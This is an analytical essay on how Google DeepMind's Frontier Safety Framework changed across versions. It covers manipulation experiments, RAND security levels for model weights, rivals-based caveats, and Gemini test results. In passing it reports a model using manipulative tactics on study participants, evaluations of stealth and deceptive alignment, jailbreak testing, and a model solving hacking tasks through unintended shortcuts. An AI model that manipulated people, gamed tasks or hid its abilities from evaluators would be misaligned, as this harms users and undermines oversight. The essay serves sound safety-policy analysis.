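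### Did the model manipulate people?

The researchers measured how often the model tried to manipulate people, which they called its propensity, by using another language model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations. The tactics came from the 2024 work and included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These rates are approximate because the judging model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of harder ones.

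Compared with non-explicit steering, explicit steering more than tripled the share of responses with a manipulative tactic but did not significantly change how persuasive the model was on policy. People's beliefs tended to change less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

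Much of the effect may therefore have come from ordinary argument. Akbulut and colleagues call their main measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts every change of mind, however the model caused it. They also suggest that conversation helped participants engage with the technical details of the investments, which would be a fairly benign form of influence. This is a problem for a level defined by "manipulative capabilities", because the tests can show that a model changes minds without showing that it does so by manipulation. The distinction may not matter much if the company cares only about outcomes, but then "persuasion" would be a more accurate name for the domain.

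### From a small bonus to severe harm

King (2026) announced the study in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* and described its method as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world". King also cautioned that what happened in the laboratory does not necessarily predict what people would do outside it.

The size of the gap is easier to see by breaking down the harm that the level is about. In a simple case, the additional expected harm is roughly

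*N* × *p* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of people who talk to the model, *p* is the extra probability that one of them acts differently because of it, and *h* is the average harm when someone does. The experiments estimate *p* for choices involving a dollar or three. They say nothing about *N*, and the researchers deliberately kept *h* close to zero, because causing participants real harm would be unethical.

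Even *p* may be very different in practice. People are probably more careful with their savings than with a small bonus, which would lower *p*. But someone who had confided in a chatbot for months might be much easier to influence than a stranger after five exchanges. The researchers did not study companionship or romance, or manipulation by voice and video. The formula also doesn't cover damage to a whole society beyond the sum of harms to individuals, such as a loss of trust in elections.

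The flip measure is also a poor guide to whether a change was "substantial", since moving from 49 to 51 counts as a flip. The experiments are better suited to comparing models. If a new model were far more persuasive than its predecessor under the same conditions, that would be a good reason to investigate further. The experiments cannot show where the critical level lies, so the company still has to use its judgement to decide that.

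Three weeks after announcing the study, Google DeepMind published v3.1 with the definition and the "exploratory" note unchanged. It also did not add a tracked level for manipulation, although small experiments are probably more informative about significant harm than about severe harm.

### OpenAI's opposite decision

OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy in the first version of its framework. It removed the persuasion category in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added one for manipulation.

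OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It said persuasion did "not fit the criteria" but did not go through them one by one.

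OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that the company appeared to no longer treat persuasion as a core risk.

The two companies may disagree less about the facts than their decisions suggest. Google DeepMind also thinks that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. Under OpenAI's last criterion, those are reasons not to track the risk at all, but Google DeepMind used them only to argue against more expensive security for the model's weights.

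Having a level doesn't mean a company's current models are better protected. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade people on harmful topics, while the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never complied when the topics were extreme.

### Why September 2025

Google DeepMind probably didn't add the level to imitate OpenAI. It left persuasion out of v1.0 when OpenAI was tracking it, and added manipulation after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion.

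Earlier research explains why the company was interested in manipulation, but not why it added the level when it did. El-Sayed and colleagues published their work a month before v1.0, so the company already knew about the mechanisms they described, and about its own persuasion results for Gemini 1.0, when it left manipulation out of that version.

Google DeepMind does seem to have later gained a better way to measure the risk. When v3.0 came out, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that, according to a company representative, the company had developed new evaluations, including studies with human participants. A threshold is of little use without a test for it, so this could be a reason to add the level in 2025 and not in 2024. But progress in measuring persuasion doesn't show that persuasion could cause severe harm, and Flynn and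 colleagues did not cite any finding that it could.

The matching category in the EU's Code of Practice explains the timing better. The company had advance notice of it, because the category was already in the sample framework that METR based on the Code's third draft. The company's focus on outcomes also fits European law. Akbulut and colleagues note that the AI Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by the resulting harm, and argue that tests before release should also cover the process of manipulation.

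But OpenAI signed the same Code without restoring persuasion to its main framework, so the Code did not force Google DeepMind to add a critical capability level for manipulation. Most likely, the company was already studying manipulation and developing tests for it, and the Code gave it a reason to turn that work into a formal level that summer.

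## Security levels and the caveat about industry-wide adoption

Most of Google DeepMind's safeguards work only while Google controls the computers a model runs on. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on other machines, where Google's filters and account checks don't apply, and can retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Google could not repair or recall the copy.

The thief would also get a very expensive product cheaply. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) estimated that training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million, and that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights. At least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked permanently.

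### What each RAND level protects against

Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale of security levels since version 2.0 of its framework. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources. They then defined five security levels, each strong enough to stop one of these groups and all the weaker ones.

| RAND level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the protection involved |
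|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multi-factor authentication, basic access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres, weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them; two independent layers of security |
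| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, key protections built into hardware; four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks; eight independent layers |

A company can't make up for a gap in one area of security by spending more on another, because a thief needs only one way in. One tool RAND mentioned is a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

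The step from level 2 to level 3 matters a great deal for the framework. RAND did not count insiders among the threats that level 2 should stop, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Level 4 is the first that should stop most state operations. Level 5 was out of reach in 2024, and RAND thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since proposed the first requirements for level 5.

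When Google DeepMind recommends a RAND security level, it means RAND's goals and principles, not the specific measures RAND lists for that level. This is defensible, since RAND said its lists were not a compliance standard. But as a result, an outsider can't simply check Google's security against the list.

### From v1.0's tiers to v2.0's recommendations

In v1.0, Google DeepMind used its own five tiers. It gave rough RAND equivalents for the upper four, based on an interim paper that RAND had published in 2023:

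- Tier 0 is ordinary industry security.
- Tier 1 limits access to the raw weights of the most valuable models and keeps models in development apart from those in use. It is roughly RAND level 3.
- Tier 2 stops people outside the core research team from getting at the weights on their own, with exceptions for business need. It falls between RAND levels 3 and 4.
- Tier 3 requires anyone who still has such access to use a hardened, closely logged workstation. It is roughly RAND level 4.
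- Tier 4 keeps the weights away from people almost entirely, using specialised hardware. It is roughly RAND level 5.

In v2.0, the company replaced these tiers with RAND's levels and recommended one for each kind of misuse.

| Dangerous ability | v2.0 | v3.0 | v3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2 | 2 | 2+ |
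| Cheap automated attacks on poorly defended organisations | 2 | Removed | Removed |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered | 2 | 2+ |
| Substantial acceleration of AI research | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Full automation of AI research | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The recommended security levels for weapons and cyberattacks were lower than a reader of v1.0 might have expected. The recommendation was RAND level 2, which is below every tier except the one for ordinary security, since Tier 1 was close to RAND level 3.

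Another part of v1.0 suggests that in May 2024 the company expected to need more security than it recommended nine months later. The second level of deployment mitigations in v1.0, on which the company later based its v2.0 misuse process, included security tier 2, which is at least RAND level 3. In v2.0, the company recommended only RAND level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks. It didn't break a promise, since v1.0 assigned no tiers to abilities.

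Google may have needed to do little to meet the lower recommendations. In v2.0, Google DeepMind called them minimums for the whole field and said its own security might commonly exceed them. RAND also understood from many of its experts that organisations often already had many of the lower-level measures in place.

### The reasons for the levels

In its February 2025 post, Google DeepMind said it had drawn on "wider research" to develop the security levels. RAND's final report came out between v1.0 and v2.0 of the framework, so this is a plausible case of learning from outside work. But RAND provided only the scale, and Google DeepMind still had to decide which level each capability needed.

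For weapons, Google DeepMind reasoned that a leak could do great damage, but that the people a model would help most have few resources and probably could not steal it. The weakness in this argument is that the thief and the user could be different people. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or an employee could publish them, and an attacker with few resources would then only need to download them.

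For cyberattacks, the company thought that better AI would also help defenders, so the net harm from a model's theft was unclear. It gave this as a reason against security with "higher costs to innovation". In v3.0, Google DeepMind acknowledged that well-resourced state attackers might want a model useful for cyberattacks, but still recommended level 2, which should not be expected to stop them. It relied on automated defences and on society adapting after a theft.

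Google DeepMind did not detail how security measures would hold back innovation, but RAND's interviews give some idea. Researchers need to work with a model's weights to study and improve it, and every restriction slows this work. Some of the experts RAND interviewed said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell sharply, for example to a few dozen at most. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND expected level 4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below it, and possibly to require changes to how companies set up their data centres.

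These drawbacks are a legitimate consideration, and the company had already acknowledged them in v1.0, published in May 2024, where it wrote that it needed to balance reducing risk against "fostering access and innovation". v2.0 added a judgement about where that balance lay, but it did not estimate how much research would slow down or how much more likely a theft would become.

The company recommended stronger security for models capable of AI research because a thief could use a stolen one to build more powerful models, and so gain the other dangerous abilities. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommended "exceptional security" despite the cost. In v3.0, it added a reason not to go beyond level 3 for a model that merely accelerates research. It expected the acceleration to come from several models built into how the company works, so a thief with only the weights would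 gain less.

But those methods can leak too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation is enough to pass on some research ideas. A company could therefore protect its weights well and still lose much of what would help a rival or hostile state catch up.

### Level 2+

In v3.1, Google DeepMind raised its recommendation for all three misuse levels to Security Level 2+, which is RAND level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The extra measures may include a dedicated team for insider risk, isolated environments for untrusted inputs, and round-the-clock incident response. The company also extended its security aims to cover unauthorised modification as well as theft, since someone who secretly altered a model could remove its safeguards without stealing it.

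Google DeepMind places Level 2+ below RAND's level 3, though the two cover much the same attackers. In v3.1, level 3 may include everything in 2+, plus measures to stop anyone from accessing the weights on their own, to harden the infrastructure and to keep data from leaving. Leaving the first of these measures out of 2+ is awkward, because an employee who can reach the weights without a colleague's approval is one of the most obvious insider threats.

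The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* still calls the new standard especially valuable, because people increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. That is fair, but RAND had given the same warning in 2024, before Google DeepMind chose level 2 for v2.0 and kept it in v3.0. The company either changed its mind about a known risk or had some other reason to act in 2026. Its explanation for the weapons level doesn't settle which, because it is still an argument that low security is enough.

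Anthropic had moved in the other direction in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from one of its main security standards, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It was mostly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of talking a model past its safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. The two companies had similar information but reached different conclusions about insiders, so Google DeepMind's change wasn't an obvious step.

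### How the caveat changed

The new security levels in v2.0 came with a caveat about what other companies do. v1.0 had no such caveat and described Google DeepMind's safeguards without mentioning whether rivals had similar ones.

In v2.0, Google DeepMind said that certain safeguards have much less social value if developers do not apply them broadly. It presented these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It also thought the security levels would be effective only if the entire field applied them, and wrote that the field as a whole must adopt level 4 security for models that can automate AI research.

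The passage starts with "certain" safeguards but ends with all "the protocols described in this Framework", which include testing. The argument for the caveat does not apply to testing. Google may gain less from protecting its model's weights if no rival protects theirs, but it still needs to know whether its own model can help someone build a weapon, even if rivals don't test theirs.

In v3.0, Google DeepMind removed the words "may depend on" and stopped telling readers to treat the safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively. In both v3.0 and v3.1, it kept the claim that its safeguards would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

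The company did not explain the deletion. One possible reason is that Google signed the EU's Code of Practice two months before v3.0. A company that uses its framework to show it meets its legal duties can hardly say in the same document that it may not follow the framework if rivals don't.

V3.0 also gave rivals' behaviour a new role in two of the tests for accepting a risk:

- When judging whether to release a model that has reached a misuse level, the company can consider what rival models can do and how well their developers have safeguarded them. If other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, it says, releasing its own probably adds little risk.
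- When judging the security of the weights, it can accept less than the recommended level if its measures "match or exceed" those applied to similar models.

Both tests remain in v3.1. For models that have reached an ML R&D level, the security test mentions rivals but the release test does not.

Suppose a new Gemini model reached the cyber level while Google's security was at level 2, below the recommended 2+. If a rival kept a similar model at level 2, Google DeepMind could cite that as a reason to consider its own security adequate. In v2.0, the company said only that its adoption of the framework might depend on others. Since v3.0, it has had a specific way to consider a rival's weaker protection in an ordinary decision. Deleting "may depend on" therefore made the caveat sound firmer than it was in practice.

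A smaller edit supports the same conclusion. In v2.0, the company said it might change a recommended security level if its model was no more capable than other widely available models "that have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In v3.0, it replaced that condition with publicly available models "that have weaker security applied". Under the old wording, the company would have been responding to evidence that an ability was less dangerous than it had thought, which would count as learning. It can now respond to a rival's weaker security even if the ability is just as dangerous as before.

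### How much one company's security is worth

An example with invented numbers helps test the claim behind the caveat. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, each has a 20% chance of having its model stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that all five avoid theft is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 67%.

| Situation | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
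|---|---|
| Five developers, each with a 20% chance | 67% |
| One developer cuts its chance to 2%, the others stay at 20% | 60% |
| All five cut their chance to 2% | 10% |
| A single developer with a 20% chance | 20% |
| A single developer with a 2% chance | 2% |

In general, if a developer cuts its own chance of theft from *p* to *q*, the chance of at least one theft falls by

(*p* − *q*) × *S*,

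where *S* is the probability that nobody else loses a model. With four other developers at 20%, *S* is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so an improvement of 18 percentage points reduces the overall risk by only about 7. If the other four had already cut their chances to 2%, *S* would be about 0.92 and the same improvement would be worth about 17 points.

The company is therefore right that its security helps less when others don't follow. But a reduction of seven percentage points a year is substantial if a theft could lead to a mass-casualty attack. One company's security achieves nothing only if *S* is zero, meaning that someone else is certain to lose an equally dangerous model. It would also achieve almost nothing if a rival had openly published such a model. In any other case, the claim that security helps "only if all" developers adopt it is much too strong.

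Another assumption in the example is that the first theft does all the damage. That may be roughly right if the thief publishes the weights. If thieves keep the weights private, each theft could give another group a dangerous model, and the number of thefts would matter. One developer's improvement would then reduce the expected number of thefts from 1 a year to 0.82, a reduction of 0.18 regardless of what the other four did.

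The caveat could be stronger if thieves who fail against Google move on to an easier target, because Google's security could then reduce the overall risk by less than seven points. Google DeepMind has not published an estimate of this effect.

### The case for the caveat

Even if securing model weights has large benefits, a company has little incentive to do it alone. It pays for the security and accepts slower research, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Its rivals can release models sooner and take its customers. If every company reasons this way, they may all end up with less security than they would choose together. Google DeepMind called this a collective-action problem in February 2025 and urged developers to speed up work on common standards, because strong security takes time to build.

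Anthropic makes a more ambitious version of the argument in the July 2026 edition of its policy. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concludes that acting alone could make the world less safe. This is possible, but a company with a commercial interest in continuing has an obvious reason to find the argument convincing.

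The pause argument is also a weaker reason to delay security. Locking down the weights may slow a company's research somewhat, but it doesn't stop it, so the company can remain near the frontier. Better security might even help it stay ahead by keeping its models away from competitors.

### Waiting for others

One objection to the caveat is that it gives every company an excuse to wait. If all five developers in the example said that their adoption might depend on the others, all could stay at 20% without breaking their word.

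A defender of the caveat could argue that a conditional promise is more honest than an unconditional one that the company would drop under pressure. Conditional promises can also lead to cooperation. If five companies each promise to reach level 3 once the other four have agreed to do the same, they can all act together. But this works only if everyone knows what will trigger the promise. Google DeepMind did not say in v2.0 which organisations had to act, what counted as a similar protocol, or what it would do once they had acted, so it could wait without giving rivals any particular reason to act.

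Google would also struggle to verify whether a rival's weights are at level 2 or level 3, because companies have good reasons to keep the details of their security secret. An outside inspector could solve this problem. In a separate report on how the US government could strengthen AI companies' security, RAND looked at how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare sectors. It found that a successful system needs capable institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance and a means of enforcement. Google DeepMind's call for common standards covers only the requirements.

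### Letting the least careful company set the standard

Under the tests introduced in v3.0, Google DeepMind can accept security that matches the level "applied to other models with similar capabilities", but it does not say which models. The standard could be the best-protected rival model, the average or the worst. If it is the worst, one careless competitor would be enough to justify weaker security at Google, and other companies could then use Google's weaker security to justify weakening their own.

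The reasoning is sound in some cases. If a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, expensive protection for Google's version would achieve little. Filters would also achieve little if a popular public model already gives the same dangerous help without restrictions. But a rival can offer a model to the public while keeping its weights secret. Weaker security at the rival then makes theft more likely but not certain, so Google's own security still reduces the risk.

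The reasoning becomes more dangerous when several companies use it at once, because each can judge its own contribution correctly and still miss much of what they could achieve together. In the example, each of the five developers could correctly say that improving its own security would reduce the overall risk by only about seven points. These estimates add up to about 37 points, but the risk falls by more than 57 if all five improve.

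The rules limit this somewhat, because a governance body still has to find the risk of a release acceptable, and rivals' safeguards are only one factor it can consider. But Google DeepMind does not promise to tell the public when a comparison with a rival has affected its decision.

### When there are no equals

The caveat makes least sense for a company that is ahead. If Google were the first to build a model with some dangerous ability, attackers could not steal an equivalent one from a rival. Google would be like the single developer in the example, where better security cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. This is also when a theft would matter most, because it would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere.

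On a charitable reading, the caveat already allows for this. It refers to "all relevant organisations", and if only one company has a model at a critical level, that company may be the only relevant one. The rule for lowering a recommended security level also concerns models that are no more capable than others on the market. But neither v3.0 nor v3.1 commits the company to higher standards when it is in the lead. If the caveat were really about rivals, such a commitment would put the company at little competitive disadvantage, since it would apply only when no rival was close.

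### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have comparable rules, so Google DeepMind's caveat isn't unusual. The differences are in how each company limits its own discretion.

When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune reported that critics objected to this. But OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

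Anthropic adopted a rewritten policy in February 2026, partly because of what it said it had learned from more than two years of using the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company had previously presented some of those recommendations as commitments it would meet alone. For example, Anthropic now recommends security at roughly RAND level 4 for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons, but does not promise to reach that level by itself. Google DeepMind's recommendation for weapons is lower, but it covers attackers with fewer resources, so the two are not directly comparable.

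| | Google DeepMind, v3.1 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When rivals' weaker safeguards can count | When judging the release of a model at a misuse level, or the security of weights | After a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | When arguing that its own models add little to the risk from the industry as a whole |
| Limit on how far it can go | Security can match that of similar models | Safeguards must stay more protective | Must still carry out its own company plan |
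| What it must tell the public | Nothing specific | That it is making an adjustment | How the comparison affected its assessment, if the industry-wide risk is high |
| Rule for when it is ahead | None | None needed, since the clause applies only after a rival's release | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case for safety, or no longer has a significant lead |

Anthropic also requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent-minded oversight body, to approve any decision that relies heavily on such a comparison. Under another rule, if all competitors with similarly advanced models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying its own work if necessary.

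These rules address some of the objections to Google DeepMind's caveat, but their conditions are hard to meet. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic must also have "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, or strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful. Neither promise would apply in the more likely situation, where several companies are close together and some are more careful than others. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing, but that leaves the decision to its judgement, much as Google DeepMind's framework does.

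## What applying the framework to Gemini models showed

When Google DeepMind wrote v2.0, it could use test results from Gemini 2.0 and earlier models. For v3.0 it could also use results from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think, and for v3.1, results from Gemini 3 Pro as well. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon more than five months after v3.1, so Argon's results can show only how v3.1 works in practice, not why the company made that revision.

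### Gemini 2.0 and the experience behind v2.0

There is little public evidence about Gemini 2.0. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the company's summaries of how it built and tested each model, has cards for 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite but none for 2.0 Pro. According to the index, Google released 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compared Gemini 2.0 with 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.0 Pro had improved on medium-difficulty hacking tasks but still failed most of the hard ones. On weapons, testers could already get from 2.0 many of the ideas that 2.5 Pro gave in more detail. Google DeepMind said its evaluations of 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

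None of this looks like a discovery that would force a company to rewrite its framework. For example, it doesn't explain why Google DeepMind removed the autonomy domain or added the safety case process.

Deceptive alignment is a possible exception. Google DeepMind wrote that it had improved its tests of stealth and situational awareness so much since evaluating Gemini 2.0 that the results were no longer comparable. So it had already tried to measure these abilities in Gemini 2.0. If it ran those tests before February 2025, the people drafting the new section had some practical experience of the problem. But the company gave no date for the tests, and it may have run them because it had already decided to add the section.

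According to a footnote, the hacking scores of an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had risen significantly since Google first reported them, probably because of better post-training and better software around the model. Such gains don't require a sixfold increase in effective compute, so they would have been a good reason to drop the old testing schedule, though Google didn't give them as one.

### The first alert

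Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, seven weeks after v2.0 of the framework. The company tested the model in the four domains v2.0 covers: weapons, cyberattacks, ML R&D and deceptive alignment. The table compares its results with those of the next two models.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition applied | v2.0 | v2.0 | v3.0 |
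| Hard tasks solved, older hacking suite | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | Suite retired |
| Hard tasks solved, "key skills" hacking benchmark | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Simulated end-to-end attacks completed | – | – | 0 of 13 |
| AI research tasks, average score | 0.73 | 0.96 | Better, but below the alert threshold |
| Situational awareness challenges solved | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Stealth challenges solved | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
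| Alert thresholds reached | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Critical levels reached | None | Weapons level not ruled out at launch | None |

The stealth scores fell less than they appear to have, because the company left out one challenge for Deep Think that earlier models could solve and assumed that Deep Think could solve it too.

In the hacking tests, a model has to break into a simulated server and find a hidden piece of information. The hard tasks require the skill of an experienced professional. A model gets credit for a task if any one of many attempts succeeds, so the scores don't measure how reliably it succeeds.

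Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most of the hard tasks, but it did well enough overall to cross the alert threshold for helping with high-impact cyberattacks. This was the first alert recorded for a Gemini model. Google DeepMind thought a revised model might reach the critical level within the next few months, so it tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. This was roughly the response set out in v1.0. The company did not publish the threshold or the full response plan.

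For a new version released in May, the company repeated only some of the hacking tests. It reasoned that the March version had been far enough below the other levels for its results to cover the update too. This was an early form of the lighter check that the company later wrote into v3.1, so that check seems to come from practice.

To assess ML R&D capabilities, the company ran five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that take people several hours, leaving out two that needed internet access. It reported that 2.5 Pro averaged roughly 10–30% of expert performance. It had no dedicated test for the lower ML R&D level, which concerned doubling the pace of AI progress, so it argued that a model this weak at research tasks could hardly speed up research as a whole. Trying to apply a threshold it couldn't measure may have led the company to drop the "2x" figure in v3.0,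 though it never said so.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's documentation

Critics complained in 2025 that Google had put Gemini 2.5 Pro in people's hands before publishing proper safety documentation. The dates support them:

- **25 March:** Google released the experimental version.
- **16 April:** The company published the first card. In that version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), it promised reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".
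- **9 May:** The company updated the card, which by then contained the results for all four domains. It had published some of them slightly earlier, because the update includes corrections.
- **17 June:** The full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), carries this date, twelve weeks after the first release.

Google DeepMind said in the April card that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. The June report was not late by that schedule.

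Calling a model "experimental" does not make it less capable, which weakens this position. If 2.5 Pro had been able to help someone build a weapon, it could have done so in March. The tests showed that it had not reached that level, but outsiders had to wait weeks to learn this.

v2.0 made the same distinction, requiring a safety case only before general availability. Google DeepMind closed that gap in v3.0, four months after the May card. The company did not connect the change to 2.5 Pro, but it may have learned from its experience with that model that the old rule was too narrow, or the complaints may have made the rule harder to defend.

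Google DeepMind's documentation improved. The Deep Think card contained full results from the start. In November 2025, the company published a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), it promised more essential information than earlier cards had given.

### Deep Think and the weapons level

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think tests several hypotheses in parallel before it answers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, the model scored 60.7% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 31.6% for 2.5 Pro. The company ran its full set of evaluations because of such "exceptional differences".

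This supports what the company's general counsel, Tom Lue, said when v2.0 came out, that models were gaining abilities from the computing power used when they run. But Google had also given Deep Think extra training in multi-step reasoning, which may also explain some of its gains.

The important result was that Google DeepMind concluded Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for weapons. It based this mainly on the model's general abilities and the judgement of eight internal and seven external experts, who worked through scenarios to see what an attacker with few resources could get from the model. The experts estimated that it gave substantially more help than web searches in some parts of an attack. The company could not yet say whether the model had also reached the critical level.

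Google DeepMind released Deep Think anyway, with safeguards designed for a model that had reached the level:

- The model and the software around it blocked answers that would materially help with an attack.
- Limits on use made it harder to extract information through many small requests.
- An automated system flagged possible misuse for people to review, and they could disable accounts.
- Testers kept attacking the safeguards, including with jailbreaks.

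The company wrote a safety case based on these measures and the results of the attacks, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. This is the clearest sign that the company used the v2.0 process in practice, since it followed the process for a model that had not definitely reached a critical level.

It is much harder to tell whether the review made a difference, because the company did not say whether the council had asked for changes or delayed the launch. When the council approved the release, the outside testers had only interim results on weapons and cyberattacks and were still working on deceptive alignment. The company thought its own tests were enough to show that the model was below the deceptive alignment levels.

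Google DeepMind said its security protections were already in line with RAND level 2, the level that v2.0 recommended for weapons. This supports the suspicion that meeting the recommendation required little beyond what Google was already doing.

Google DeepMind probably learned from Deep Think that tests can be inconclusive. The definition of a critical capability level (CCL) implies that a model has either reached it or not, but after months of work the company couldn't tell whether Deep Think had. By November it had a standing category for such cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL", and a rule to apply safeguards to any model in that category.

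The other lesson is that test scores may not be enough. Experts' judgement played a large part in triggering the weapons alert, and in v3.1 the company made explicit that such judgement can count towards an alert threshold.

### Gemini 3 Pro under a new weapons threshold

Google DeepMind published v3.0 of the framework seven weeks after the Deep Think card. When it applied v3.0 to Gemini 3 Pro in November, it reported that later analysis had answered the question still open about Deep Think, finding that the model had not reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold for weapons. Google DeepMind said v3.0 was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

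The old level concerned a large increase in someone's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one depends on whether the model's help would produce additional expected harm on a severe scale in particular scenarios. The company explained that it had previously focused mainly on what a model could do in isolation. A model might know a great deal of biology without making an attack much more likely, because the attacker would still need materials and laboratory skills. This is a good reason for the change, which came soon after a case in which the company had struggled with that problem.

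But the timing is also what one would expect if the company had found the old threshold inconvenient. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions, particularly on planning cloning experiments, and about the same on a difficult virology test. Nobody outside the company can tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have crossed the old alert threshold. The finding that Deep Think was below the critical level does not prove the alert was a mistake, because alerts are supposed to come before a model reaches that level.

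Some of the other evidence supports the company's reading. The company kept its weapons safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro, so the change did not save it much work. Outside testers found that the model saved trained users some time with chemistry and biology but gave less skilled users little help and sometimes hindered them. The company also considered early results from a Panoplia Laboratories experiment on whether language models helped novices with physical laboratory work, which is a more direct test of the risk than any written one. The experiment included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro.

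Outside testers rated Gemini 3 Pro's potential for misuse in radiological and nuclear risks "moderate", the second-lowest grade on a four-point scale. Because the model was below the critical level, version 3.0 had no formal category for this finding, and the company could only describe its safeguards as precautionary. Five months later, it added a tracked level for weapons, which would cover such findings. The company may have added the level to fill this gap. This is an inference, but it explains the new tier better than the short note that accompanied v3.1.

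### Outgrowing the tests

Gemini 3 Pro again crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. It solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks in the key-skills benchmark, including two through unintended shortcuts, which the company decided to count. The company now gave 6 as the figure for Gemini 2.5 models, although its earlier cards had reported 4. It had changed some details of the tests, so some of the increase from 4 to 11 may not be due to better models.

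A benchmark that a model nearly completes can no longer show how far the model is from the critical level. The company had expected this and built 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete, multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and the company concluded that the model was still below the critical level. This is convincing evidence that the company learned about how to test, but that learning did not require a change to the framework.

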